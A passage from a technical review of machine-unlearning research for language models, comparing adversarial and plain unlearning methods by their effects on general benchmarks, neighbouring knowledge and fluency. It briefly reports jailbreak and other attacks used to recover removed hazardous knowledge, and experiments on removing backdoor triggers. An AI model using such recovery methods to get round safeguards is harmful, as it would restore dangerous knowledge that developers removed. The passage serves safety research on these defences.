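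The share is smaller because the adversarial models had lost more accuracy to begin with, not because they relearned more slowly. The two examples restored an average of 15.9 points with the adversary and 15.7 without it. The adversarial models started about 5.5 points lower and finished about 5.3 points lower, so the attacker still ended up with a worse model.

These figures also make it harder to attribute to the adversary the 1.2-point drop in MMLU seen when it is added to RMU. Both runs used the same unlearning method, but the biology score fell further with the adversary, to 25.0%, than with RMU alone, to 31.9%. A plain RMU run with less weight on the retain set might also have reached 25%, and might have lost a point of MMLU in doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues say that they focus on the Pareto frontier, the set of results where one measure can improve only if another gets worse. But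 they report only one point for each method here, so the difference in MMLU at equal forgetting remains unknown.

### Harry Potter, refusals and backdoors

The same group also removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B-chat. Their baseline, which trains the model towards generic rewritings of the books and away from the original text, lowered its MMLU score from 46.7% to 45.6%. Adding the adversary lowered the score to 43.9%. This further loss of 1.7 points was again larger than the loss from unlearning alone, which was 1.1 points.

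The gain in robustness depended on the type of prompt used to recover the knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues used a familiarity score from 0 to 1, which measures how much knowledge of the books the model's answers show. When the prompt included summaries of the books, the adversary reduced the score from 0.116 to 0.039. With jailbreak prompts the score fell from 0.066 to 0.034, and with questions in Spanish from 0.038 to 0.012. With snippets of the original text it barely changed, from 0.032 to 0.028.

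All of these scores are much lower than the original model's, which ranged from 0.463 to 0.705. Plain unlearning had already removed most of the measured familiarity, so the adversary added only a modest improvement. The group describes the experiment as improving robustness without sacrificing performance on other topics, but acknowledges that MMLU was the exception to the improvement.

Two experiments outside unlearning also indicate how much adversarial training lowers general benchmark scores. In refusal training on Llama-3-8B, adding attacks on both the embeddings and the inner layers lowered MMLU from 63.9% to 61.3%. The success rate of one automated jailbreak method, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, fell from 14.3% to 3.3%. Compliance with harmless requests barely changed, going from 100% to 99.8%.

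The second experiment removed backdoors, hidden trigger phrases that make a model behave harmfully. The adversary lowered the MMLU score by less than one point in this experiment. Neither task requires the model to lose knowledge, so the figures do not apply directly to unlearning, but they are similar in size to the losses for RMU and Harry Potter.

### GA and NPO on RWKU, and the effect of the retain loss

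Yuan and colleagues tested more combinations, running GA and NPO on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each method on each model without a retain loss, with the ordinary prediction loss on retain text, and with a KL loss. Any retain loss had the same weight as the forget loss. This gives 12 comparisons between training with and without the adversary.

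RWKU scores general ability on reasoning, truthfulness (whether the model avoids common misconceptions) and factuality (how well it recalls general facts). The next table shows how much each score changed when the adversary was added.

| Method and retain loss | Llama-3: reasoning | Llama-3: truthfulness | Llama-3: factuality | Llama-3.1: reasoning | Llama-3.1: truthfulness | Llama-3.1: factuality |
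|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, none | −0.3 | −2.4 | −0.2 | −3.4 | −2.8 | −19.9 |
| GA, prediction loss | +1.8 | −1.4 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| GA, KL loss | −0.3 | −1.8 | −3.5 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| NPO, none | −1.2 | −2.0 | +0.1 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| NPO, prediction loss | +2.3 | −1.4 | +1.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| NPO, KL loss | +0.8 | +0.2 | +1.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

*Change due to the adversary, in points, calculated from the scores of Yuan and colleagues.*

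For NPO, the changes are small and go in both directions. Averaged over the six NPO pairs, reasoning did not change, truthfulness fell by 0.6 points and factuality rose by 0.1. Truthfulness is the only score that moved in a fairly consistent direction across all 12 pairs. It fell in nine of them, and the average change over all 12 was a drop of 1.1 points. These averages do not show whether the changes exceed the random variation between runs.

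The adversary had a much larger effect on forgetting. On questions about the people to forget, the NPO models scored between 38% and 46% without it and between 15% and 22% with it. When Yuan and colleagues attacked NPO models with optimised strings of tokens, scores rose nearly twice as much for models trained without the adversary as for those trained with it. Knowledge about related people also declined with the adversary, but NPO's three general scores barely fell.

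GA without a retain loss is the clear exception. On Llama-3.1, it lowered factuality from 61.2% to 48.7% without the adversary and to 28.8% with it. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method has almost no side effects on general ability. Their results support this for NPO, but not for this version of GA, which lost more than half of the original score with the adversary.

The retain loss protects the model by opposing part of each update. If a change to the weights makes the retain text less likely, the prediction loss on that text rises, and its gradient pulls the weights back. The KL loss similarly opposes changes to the whole set of predicted probabilities. It starts at zero and grows as the predictions drift from the original model's. GA without either loss has no term opposing its updates, and its forget loss is unbounded.

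Both kinds of retain loss prevented the collapse on Llama-3.1. The adversary lowered factuality from 53.9% to 52.7% with the prediction loss, and from 59.0% to 57.3% with the KL loss. Without an adversary, the KL loss preserved more factuality than the prediction loss in all four comparisons. Similarly, in Sheshadri and colleagues' work on refusal training, a KL penalty generally worked better than mixing in ordinary training on benign text.

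NPO's shrinking gradient also protects factuality. Without a retain loss, NPO scored 61.8% on the same model without the adversary and 61.4% with it. The severe drop appeared only when the method had neither a retain loss nor a forget loss that limits its own updates.

Even that combination did not always cause a severe loss. Llama-3, trained using GA with no retain loss, scored 49.6% on factuality without the adversary and 49.4% with it. Llama-3 had also unlearned less. With the adversary, it still scored 57.2% on questions about the people to forget, compared with 30.2% for Llama-3.1. GA alone had already lowered Llama-3.1's factuality score by 12.5 points, so the adversary may only have sped up a collapse that was under way.

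Part of the retain loss's protection comes from weaker unlearning. In the adversarial GA runs on Llama-3.1, the score on the people to forget was 30.2% without a retain loss, 42.0% with the prediction loss and 49.2% with the KL loss. Still, adversarial GA with the prediction loss forgot more than plain GA without a retain loss (42.0% against 52.4%) and had a higher factuality score (52.7% against 48.7%).

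Plain NPO again did better, bringing the forget score to 38.3% and leaving factuality at 61.8% without an adversary or a retain loss. As with RMU on Zephyr, the choice of unlearning method affected general ability more than adding an adversary did.

### WMDP-cyber results from 2026

Li, Zhang and colleagues, who developed AGTAO, compared 11 methods for removing cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. The original model scored 58.1% on MMLU in their tests. RMU lowered this to 57.1% and LAT to 55.9%. The adversary may not account for all of this 1.2-point gap, because LAT here is a separate method, taken from other work, and may also differ from RMU in its forget loss. Sheshadri and colleagues had earlier found a gap of the same size when they added an adversary to RMU itself on the same model.

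LAT also scored lower than RMU on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, where the group averaged three evaluations. Model utility, which combines several tests of what the model should still know, fell from 0.59 to 0.45 under RMU and to 0.41 under LAT. As before, the method with the lower general score also removed slightly more knowledge, with LAT at 26.4% on WMDP-cyber and RMU at 28.2%.

In the same comparison, a retain loss greatly improved GA's MMLU score even without an adversary. GA alone reduced MMLU to 24.7%, about the same as guessing. Adding the prediction loss on retain text raised it to 57.5%, while the score on the hazardous questions rose only from 27.3% to 29.9%.

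AGTAO trains against a latent adversary and scored 58.3% on MMLU, slightly above the original model. Its forget loss has the same form as that of SimNPO, a variant of NPO without the frozen reference model. SimNPO with a retain loss scored 57.8% on MMLU but hardly unlearned anything. Its WMDP-cyber score was 43.4%, compared with 44.0% for the original model and 25.3% for AGTAO.

This is the closest these results come to a comparison with and without the adversary, but AGTAO also adds a penalty on conflicting updates and a gate for the adversary. The comparison shows that training against an adversary need not lower MMLU scores, but it cannot separate the adversary's effect from that of the parts designed to limit the damage.

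### Circuit breaking with an adversary, and models that never learned

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) combined a latent adversary with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU. Circuit breaking makes the activations of forget texts perpendicular to their original direction, whereas RMU pushes them toward a random vector. The group used circuit breaking to suppress weapons-relevant biology knowledge in a 6.9-billion-parameter model they had trained themselves. In the adversarial version, the adversary perturbed activations at six layers and took four attack steps.

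They tested general ability on the MMLU subjects outside biology and on three tests of everyday reasoning and text prediction. They describe the effects of circuit breaking as minor, with and without the adversary, and show the scores in a bar chart, where a difference of one point would be hard to see. The model's MMLU score also could fall less than Zephyr's before reaching the level of guessing. It was 44.9% before any unlearning, about 20 points above guessing, while Zephyr's was 35 points above.

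Both versions of circuit breaking quickly became ineffective when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the unlearned biology. The latent adversary evidently gave little protection against changes to the weights.

*Deep Ignorance* mainly studies a different approach, removing the unwanted text before the model trains on it. The stricter of two filters discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The model trained on the remaining documents averaged 55.5% on MMLU and the three other general tests, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology papers, more than ten times as many as the circuit-breaking models did.

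Filtering is practical only for a developer about to train a model from scratch. The most compute-intensive version added $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 0.83% of the compute for pretraining. That is about 1,000 times the compute of the 500-step adversarial unlearning run estimated earlier, not counting the pretraining itself.

The filtered models are also a useful comparison because they are close to what unlearning tries to imitate, a model that never saw the forget set. The strictly filtered model scored 39.9% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Many of the questions contain clues to the answer, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. When they had the filtered model judge each answer without seeing the others, its score dropped to about 24%.

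RMU alone lowered Zephyr's WMDP biology score to 31.9%, already below the filtered model's score, and adding the adversary lowered it to 25.0%. Zephyr and the filtered model differ in training and ability, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but a model that had lost only the biology should still be able to use the clues. The last few points of the drop may therefore reflect damage to the model's handling of such questions more than further removal of knowledge.

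### Loss from unlearning and further loss from the adversary

The final table separates the two losses for the main comparisons. For RWKU, it shows factuality, the score that varied most. The last row compares two different methods, so its final column does not show the effect of an adversary alone.

| Experiment | Score | Original | Unlearning alone | With adversary | Change from unlearning | Further change |
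|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, WMDP, Zephyr-7B | MMLU | 59.9 | 48.0 | 56.6 | −11.9 | +8.6 |
| GA, WMDP, Zephyr-7B | AGIEval | 39.5 | 30.2 | 32.1 | −9.3 | +1.9 |
| RMU, WMDP, Zephyr-7B | MMLU | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.0 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| RMU, WMDP, Zephyr-7B | AGIEval | 39.5 | 35.8 | 33.7 | −3.7 | −2.1 |
| Harry Potter, Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 46.7 | 45.6 | 43.9 | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| GA, no retain loss, RWKU, Llama-3-8B | Factuality | 53.7 | 49.6 | 49.4 | −4.1 | −0.2 |
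| GA, no retain loss, RWKU, Llama-3.1-8B | Factuality | 61.2 | 48.7 | 28.8 | −12.5 | −19.9 |
| GA, KL loss, RWKU, Llama-3.1-8B | Factuality | 61.2 | 59.0 | 57.3 | −2.2 | −1.7 |
| NPO, no retain loss, RWKU, Llama-3.1-8B | Factuality | 61.2 | 61.8 | 61.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| NPO, KL loss, RWKU, Llama-3.1-8B | Factuality | 61.2 | 61.5 | 60.5 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| RMU and LAT, WMDP-cyber, Zephyr-7B | MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 55.9 | −1.0 | −1.2 |

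*General scores in per cent and changes in points. The WMDP and Harry Potter rows come from Sheshadri and colleagues, the RWKU rows from Yuan and colleagues, and the last row from Li, Zhang and colleagues.*

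## Loss of benign knowledge close to the forgotten topic

Unlearning can remove facts that nobody asked the model to forget. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) call this over-forgetting in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. Yuan and colleagues give the example of J.K. Rowling. A model that has forgotten who wrote Harry Potter should still be able to name Harry Potter's best friends. The same books and articles contain both facts, so a model probably represents them in overlapping ways.

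### How an adversary could widen the damage

The inner adversary changes the model's activations on a forget text until the model predicts the text again. For a sentence about the author of Harry Potter, it might strengthen whatever the activations already encode about the books. The outer step then trains the later layers to suppress the text under those changed activations. If a question about Harry's friends produces similar activations, the model may get that question wrong too. Ordinary unlearning trains only on the activations that forget texts produce without an adversary, so it should affect less of the knowledge around the topic. The retain loss may not prevent this damage, because it corrects errors only on the retain texts, which can be about unrelated topics.

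This explanation is a hypothesis that Li, Zhang and colleagues have partly tested. They took ten named entities from the forget set and ten from the retain set, and measured the cosine similarity between a vector for each entity and the adversary's perturbations. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It exceeded 0.6 for the forget entities and stayed near zero for the retain entities, so the adversary was not pushing activations towards the sampled benign concepts. But the retain entities were picked at random, so probably few of them were closely related to the forgotten ones. A benign question that mentions a forgotten entity would also share the perturbation's direction, which is the situation the hypothesis describes.

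The same group's results on TOFU suggest that an adversary can damage retained knowledge and that a penalty on conflicting updates can prevent this. TOFU's model utility score combines results on questions about the invented authors the model should still remember, real authors and the wider world. SimNPO with a retain loss, which has neither the adversary nor the penalty, scored 0.52. AGTAO scored 0.39 with the adversary but no penalty, 0.58 with the penalty but no adversary, and 0.59 with both. SimNPO was a separate baseline and may have differed in other settings, so the drop from 0.52 to 0.39 is only a rough estimate of the adversary's effect.

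### Neighbour scores on RWKU

Yuan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They unlearned ten famous people, each in a separate model, and averaged the results. The retain texts were about unrelated people, so training never directly protected facts closely related to the forgotten person.

On Llama-3-8B, NPO without a retain loss lowered the forget score from 76.9 to 40.3 and the neighbour score from 87.6 to 75.1. With the adversary, the scores fell to 15.5 and 63.3. The adversary nearly doubled the loss of neighbour knowledge, from 12.5 to 24.3 points. The table gives all 12 comparisons. Its last two columns show the points of forgetting per neighbour point lost, first for unlearning alone and then for the further change due to the adversary.

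| Method and retain loss | Forget score, without → with adversary | Neighbour score, without → with adversary | Rate, unlearning alone | Rate, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** (original: 76.9 forget, 87.6 neighbour) | | | | |
| GA, none | 68.4 → 57.2 | 79.8 → 74.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| GA, prediction loss | 68.8 → 62.6 | 81.4 → 79.7 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| GA, KL loss | 66.1 → 54.0 | 75.5 → 69.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
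| NPO, none | 40.3 → 15.5 | 75.1 → 63.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| NPO, prediction loss | 46.3 → 21.4 | 76.5 → 70.5 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| NPO, KL loss | 45.4 → 19.5 | 77.6 → 69.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** (original: 66.2 forget, 72.0 neighbour) | | | | |
| GA, none | 52.4 → 30.2 | 41.4 → 24.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| GA, prediction loss | 56.3 → 42.0 | 56.9 → 57.6 | 0.7 | no loss |
| GA, KL loss | 59.7 → 49.2 | 64.6 → 59.8 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
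| NPO, none | 38.3 → 18.7 | 66.7 → 58.6 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| NPO, prediction loss | 40.5 → 20.2 | 70.3 → 61.1 | 15.1 | 2.2 |
| NPO, KL loss | 41.4 → 20.7 | 71.6 → 63.0 | 62.0 | 2.4 |

*RWKU scores from Yuan and colleagues, with rates calculated from them.*

The neighbour score fell in 11 of the 12 pairs. Across all 12, it fell by an average of 7.2 points, compared with 1.1 points for truthfulness. For NPO, whose general scores barely changed, the adversary lowered the neighbour score by 6.0 to 11.8 points. In some cases, this was a larger relative drop than the 11.6% limit in the paper's abstract.

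The largest drop came from GA without a retain loss on Llama-3.1, where the neighbour score fell from 41.4 to 24.3. This model also lost more than half of its factuality score, so a general collapse probably caused much of the drop. With the prediction loss on retain text, the adversary barely changed the neighbour score (57.6 compared with 56.9). Even text about unrelated people can evidently protect neighbour knowledge, most likely by preventing the collapse. But the protection was incomplete, as the score still fell by 4.8 points with the KL loss.

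### The exchange rate between forgetting and neighbour knowledge

For NPO without a retain loss on Llama-3, the two rates are

$$\frac{76.9-40.3}{87.6-75.1}\approx 2.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{40.3-15.5}{75.1-63.3}\approx 2.1$$

NPO alone removed about 2.9 points of target knowledge for each point of neighbour knowledge lost. Adding the adversary removed about 2.1 more points of target knowledge for each additional neighbour point lost. This lower rate would be expected if the adversary widens the damage.

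Results for the other pairs were mixed. On the same model, the adversary's rate was higher than NPO's with the prediction loss and equal to it with the KL loss. On Llama-3.1, it was lower in all three NPO pairs. Two of those gaps are very large only because plain NPO with a retain loss lost almost no neighbour knowledge (1.7 and 0.4 points), and dividing by such small numbers gives unstable rates. For GA, the adversary had the better rate in all six pairs, but GA alone is easy to beat on this measure because it removed neighbour knowledge about as fast as target knowledge, or faster.

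Diminishing returns could also explain a lower rate for the adversary, because the last facts about a topic may be the hardest to separate from their neighbours. Peleg and colleagues found this pattern without an adversary when they varied the learning rate for GA with the prediction loss on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The original Llama-3.2-3B model contained all 25 facts to be forgotten and scored 51.1 on questions about knowledge it should retain.

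| Learning rate | Forget facts still known (%) | Retain score | Forget points per retain point, since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 51.1 | |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 40 | 45.8 | 11.3 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 | 43.8 | 16.0 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 41.4 | 3.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 39.7 | 0 |

*Learning-rate sweep by Peleg and colleagues, with rates calculated from their scores.*

The last two facts were far more damaging to remove than the first 23. Each of the 25 facts is worth 4 points, so the individual rates are rough. Separating the adversary's effect from diminishing returns would require training plain NPO harder, until it forgot as much as the adversarial version, and then comparing the neighbour scores. Yuan and colleagues do not report such a run.

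The paper's table does allow a comparison with dropping the retain loss (here a KL loss), which also increases forgetting. For plain NPO on Llama-3.1, dropping the KL loss lowered the forget score by 3.1 points and the neighbour score by 4.9, or 0.6 points of forgetting per neighbour point lost. Keeping the KL loss and adding the adversary gave 2.4. On Llama-3, dropping the KL loss gave 2.0 and adding the adversary gave 3.2. As a way to forget more than NPO with a KL loss does, adding the adversary therefore did less damage to neighbours per point of forgetting than dropping the KL loss.

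The choice of unlearning method again matters more than whether training is adversarial. On Llama-3.1 without a retain loss, adversarial NPO kept more neighbour knowledge than plain GA (58.6 against 41.4) and forgot much more of the target topic (18.7 against 52.4, where lower means more forgetting).

### Retain-set questions on MUSE

Yuan and colleagues also unlearned news articles from the MUSE benchmark in Llama-2-7B-chat. MUSE's questions about articles in the retain set measure whether the model keeps knowledge that the developer explicitly wants to preserve, though those articles need not be close to the forgotten ones. The paper's column heading mistakenly names the forget set, but its definition of the measure shows that the scores are for the retain set.

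| Method and retain loss | Forget knowledge, without → with adversary | Retained knowledge, without → with adversary | Change in retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9 | 55.2 | |
| GA, none | 53.8 → 41.7 | 44.4 → 39.6 | −4.8 |
| GA, prediction loss | 61.4 → 49.0 | 50.4 → 38.8 | −11.6 |
| GA, KL loss | 62.9 → 58.8 | 50.9 → 52.2 | +1.3 |
| NPO, none | 9.4 → 6.1 | 11.0 → 7.3 | −3.7 |
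| NPO, prediction loss | 52.1 → 45.6 | 40.2 → 39.7 | −0.5 |
| NPO, KL loss | 54.8 → 43.1 | 48.9 → 43.4 | −5.5 |

*MUSE scores from Yuan and colleagues. Changes are due to the adversary.*

Adding the adversary lowered retained knowledge in five of the six pairs, by an average of 4.1 points over all six. The largest drop was for GA with the prediction loss, although on RWKU the adversary had changed that combination's neighbour score the least on both models. With the KL loss, retained knowledge rose slightly for GA but fell by 5.5 points for NPO. Neither retain loss reliably protected retained knowledge across the two benchmarks. NPO without a retain loss had already lost 44 of its 55 points before the adversary was added, much worse than on RWKU. The group trained for ten epochs on MUSE but only one on RWKU, which may explain part of the difference. They also kept whichever checkpoint best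 balanced forgetting and retention, so the two runs in a pair may have had different amounts of training.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested RMU and the separate method LAT on the same benchmark, scored from 0 to 1. On news, retained knowledge fell from 0.35 to 0.25 under RMU and 0.22 under LAT. On books, it fell from 0.51 to 0.28 under RMU and 0.24 under LAT. Most of the loss under LAT therefore also occurred under RMU. Models retrained without the forget set scored 0.36 on news and 0.52 on books, so removing this material need not reduce other knowledge.

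### Computer security and college computer science

Two MMLU subjects test whether models that have unlearned hacking retain related benign knowledge. Computer security covers many of the same topics as WMDP-cyber but tests ordinary defensive and textbook knowledge, while college computer science is less closely related.

| Method | WMDP-cyber | Computer security | College computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
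| Original model | 44.0 | 65 | 50 |
| GA with prediction loss | 29.9 | 37 | 49 |
| NPO | 43.2 | 65 | 47 |
| PGU | 32.5 | 62 | 50 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 45 | 49 |
| LAT | 26.4 | 46 | 50 |
| AGTAO | 25.3 | 68 | 51 |

*Accuracy of Zephyr-7B in per cent, from Li, Zhang and colleagues.*

RMU lost 20 points on computer security but only one on college computer science, a sharp difference that the 1.0-point drop in overall MMLU does not show. LAT scored 46 on computer security, one point higher than RMU, which amounts to a single answer because each subject has 100 questions. RMU caused the heavy damage close to the topic without an adversary, and LAT did not add to it.

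Some of that damage is avoidable. PGU (projected-gradient unlearning) removes the part of each update that would interfere with the retain set. It lowered the WMDP score by 11.5 points and lost only three points on computer security. AGTAO, which does use an adversary, forgot more than any other method in the table. It scored three points above the original model on computer security, but that difference is well within the random error of a 100-question test. This result is consistent with the idea from TOFU that AGTAO's penalty on conflicting updates can offset the adversary's side effects. NPO kept its full score on computer security, but it unlearned almost nothing.

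### Benign questions that contain a forgotten term

Unlearning can also hurt performance on unrelated questions that happen to contain a word from the forget texts. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* replaced one wrong answer option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in the WMDP forget texts. The original Zephyr model scored slightly higher on the altered questions (59.8% against 58.4%), presumably because the odd option was easy to rule out. The model unlearned with RMU fell from 56.8% to 47.3%, and the one unlearned with NPO and a KL loss fell from 55.8% to 29.4%, close to guessing. The paper compares the term to a backdoor trigger, because the model learns during unlearning to associate the forget texts' words with disrupted activations, and the words then cause the same disruption elsewhere.

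Accuracy on the altered questions fell further when RMU pushed the activations towards a larger multiple of its random vector. An adversary also makes the forget loss harder to reduce and may similarly increase sensitivity to forgotten terms, but the paper does not test latent adversaries. The paper's remedy is to add random noise to the training targets for retain texts, which are the frozen model's activations. This raised accuracy on the altered questions to 52.3% for RMU and 48.0% for NPO with a KL loss, but the models trained with noise relearned the forgotten material faster. Protecting benign questions and resisting relearning may therefore conflict, whether training perturbs the forget term or the retain term of the objective.

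Peleg and colleagues compare several kinds of closeness to a forgotten topic in SUITE, a benchmark and training set built around four topics. For the *Challenger* disaster, the questions cover the shuttle's earlier flights, other accidents and missions, and the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the ocean floor, which shares only the name. Other questions, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, copy the form of a forget question. The team trained the models in the next table with retain questions about nearby topics, but none about the shuttle itself or unrelated uses of its name.

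| Questions that should survive | Original | GA with prediction loss | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle, apart from the disaster | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Nearby topics | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| More distant topics | 47.6 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| A shared word, different subject | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| Same form, different subject | 36.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 |

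*Accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B in per cent, from Peleg and colleagues.*

NPO's losses shrink steadily with distance in meaning, from 28 points on the shuttle to one on general knowledge. RMU lost everything about the shuttle and hardly anything about nearby topics. It also lost 14 points on questions with a shared word because, as Peleg and colleagues found, it reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" and ignored the lowercase word. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) cites earlier work in which performance fell most on questions of the same form, such as "When was Donald Trump born?" after unlearning the birth date of an Italian historian. In SUITE, performance on these questions fell sharply under GA, but all three methods lost a larger share of their score on the shuttle.

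None of the ten methods that Peleg and colleagues tested uses a latent adversary. *RippleBench* (2025) could test whether an adversary spreads the damage to more distant topics. It generates multiple-choice questions at increasing distances from a topic, and one of its two question sets starts from WMDP biology. Running it on one unlearning method with and without an adversary would show how damage changes with distance in each case.

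### Retain data from near the topic

If unlearning damages knowledge close to the forgotten topic because the retain set leaves it out, adding texts about that knowledge should help. *Opt-Out* (2024) argued early for this approach because general text may not teach the model to separate a person from related information. To unlearn a person, it builds the retain set from ten other people whose Wikipedia pages are among the most viewed of those that link to and from the target's page.

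Peleg and colleagues compared their narrower training set with the full SUITE set, which adds retain questions that are about the shuttle itself or share words or sentence forms with the forget questions. On the questions the model should retain, GA with the prediction loss scored 23.8 with the narrower set and 45.2 with the full set, while the original model scored 51.1. NPO's retain score dropped slightly, from 40.8 to 39.8, but the share of forget facts that at least one question could still elicit fell from 96% to 12%. The full set also adds reversed forget questions, which name the fact and ask for the event, so the retain data cannot account for all of the better forgetting.

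Raising the weight on the retain loss from 1 to 3 for NPO also improved the retain score from 33.1 to 39.8, and the model forgot slightly more. Retain texts closer to the forgotten topic or a higher weight might therefore have prevented some of the loss of neighbouring knowledge that Yuan and colleagues measured with the adversary.

Adding more general retain text is less useful. *RA²* (2026) tests an unlearning method designed to preserve ability next to the forgotten topic, using between 25 and 500 different WikiText passages, repeated to keep the total amount of training constant. MMLU was 56.0% with 25 passages and 56.6% with 500. One measure of adjacent knowledge was higher with 25 passages (51.8% against 41.8%), while another was lower (48.4% against 56.3%). *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) compares retain examples close to the forget set with examples typical of the whole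 retain set. It concludes that typical examples can preserve broad ability without helping the model distinguish forgotten facts from their neighbours, and that mixing the two criteria gives intermediate results.

Even retain data close to the forgotten topics did not fully protect the facts nearest to them. When Peleg and colleagues used the full SUITE set to remove all four topics in turn with NPO, accuracy on the questions closest to those topics fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, while MMLU accuracy went from 58.0% to 58.2%.

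## Fluency and the quality of generated text

Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU are often scored by comparing only the probabilities of the letters A to D, so a model can keep its score and still lose the ability to write. Suppose a damaged model gives a probability of 4% to the correct letter, 2% to each of the other three, and 90% to meaningless tokens. It gets the question right, but an answer sampled from the same probabilities would start with a meaningless token nine times out of ten. Small errors also accumulate in long answers. A model that picks a bad token 1% of the time has a 13% chance of writing 200 tokens without one, and each bad token becomes part of the text it uses to predict later tokens.

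In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found large gaps of this kind after removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested eight unlearning methods on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that require long answers. The original model scored 64% on MMLU and 7.8 out of 10 on MT-Bench. GA with the prediction loss on retain text scored 52% and 1.3. TAR, a method that trains against simulated tampering with the weights, scored 54% and 1.2. Both models kept more than 80% of their MMLU score but lost more than 80% of their MT-Bench score. They also read some of the output and concluded that poor fluency was the main problem.

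### Entropy of two- and three-word sequences

*RWKU* measures fluency by how varied a model's writing is. The model answers general instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for chat models, and a program counts every sequence of two and of three consecutive words. If $f(k)$ is the share of sequence $k$ among all sequences of the same length, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k f(k)\,\log_2 f(k)$$

The entropy is zero if one sequence makes up the whole text, and $\log_2 N$ if all $N$ sequences are different. The fluency score is a weighted average of the entropies for two-word and three-word sequences. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) gives their respective weights as 2/3 and 4/3, but these sum to 2, so a true average would use 1/3 and 2/3. Most papers report scores of around 700, which must be in hundredths of a bit, since *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*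 (2026) reports RWKU fluency scores between 4 and 7.

Unlearning research took the entropy measure from work on editing single facts in a model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used it because entropy drops when text becomes repetitive. Entropy does not depend on whether the text makes sense, as four invented answers to a question about the Eiffel Tower show.

| Answer | Two-word entropy | Three-word entropy | Score |
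|---|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Paris and the tower is tall | 2.73 | 2.75 | 274 |
| Paris tower and is the tall in tower the is | 3.17 | 3.00 | 306 |
| The tower the tower the tower the tower the tower | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100 |
| I don't know | 1.00 | 0.00 | 33 |

*Entropies in bits, and their weighted average in hundredths of a bit.*

The second answer, which contains the first answer's words in random order, scores highest. Ordinary English repeats phrases such as "the tower is", and shuffling the words breaks these up. The refusal is good English but scores lowest because it is short. Doubling the length of text that never repeats itself adds about 100 points.

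Human readers have noticed damage that entropy scores did not reflect. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 15 volunteers compared text from the paper's editing method with text from a fine-tuned model. They were 1.3 times less likely to rate the editing method's text as the more fluent, although the two methods' entropy scores differed by less than three points on both models tested.

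### Entropy with and without the adversary

Yuan and colleagues report this score for all 12 of their RWKU comparisons.

| Method and retain loss | Llama-3-8B, without → with adversary | Change | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with adversary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 704.6 | | 695.2 | |
| GA, none | 710.3 → 717.0 | +6.7 | 726.6 → 730.1 | +3.5 |
| GA, prediction loss | 710.3 → 712.1 | +1.8 | 718.5 → 718.6 | +0.1 |
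| GA, KL loss | 704.4 → 712.6 | +8.2 | 682.1 → 697.5 | +15.4 |
| NPO, none | 695.9 → 663.1 | −32.8 | 684.2 → 677.8 | −6.4 |
| NPO, prediction loss | 708.2 → 705.2 | −3.0 | 698.8 → 696.1 | −2.7 |
| NPO, KL loss | 704.9 → 697.1 | −7.8 | 695.1 → 690.2 | −4.9 |

*Entropy scores from Yuan and colleagues, with changes due to the adversary.*

The adversary lowered entropy in all six NPO pairs and raised it in all six GA pairs. Most of the changes are small. In *RWKU*'s experiments on Llama-3-8B, three lightly unlearned models that had kept their factual knowledge scored between 697 and 707, compared with 706 for the original, so scores can differ by up to about eight points without much damage to the model.

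The drop from 695.9 to 663.1 for NPO without a retain loss is well outside that range. The model's answers became about as varied as a text with 99 different sequences, down from 124. Answers that were a fifth shorter but no more repetitive would lower the score by the same amount, so the drop alone does not show that the writing got worse. Some answers could also be badly broken even though the average fell by only 33 points. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, one editing method produced a passage that ended up repeating the word "medicine", yet the method's average score was only 40 points below the original model's.

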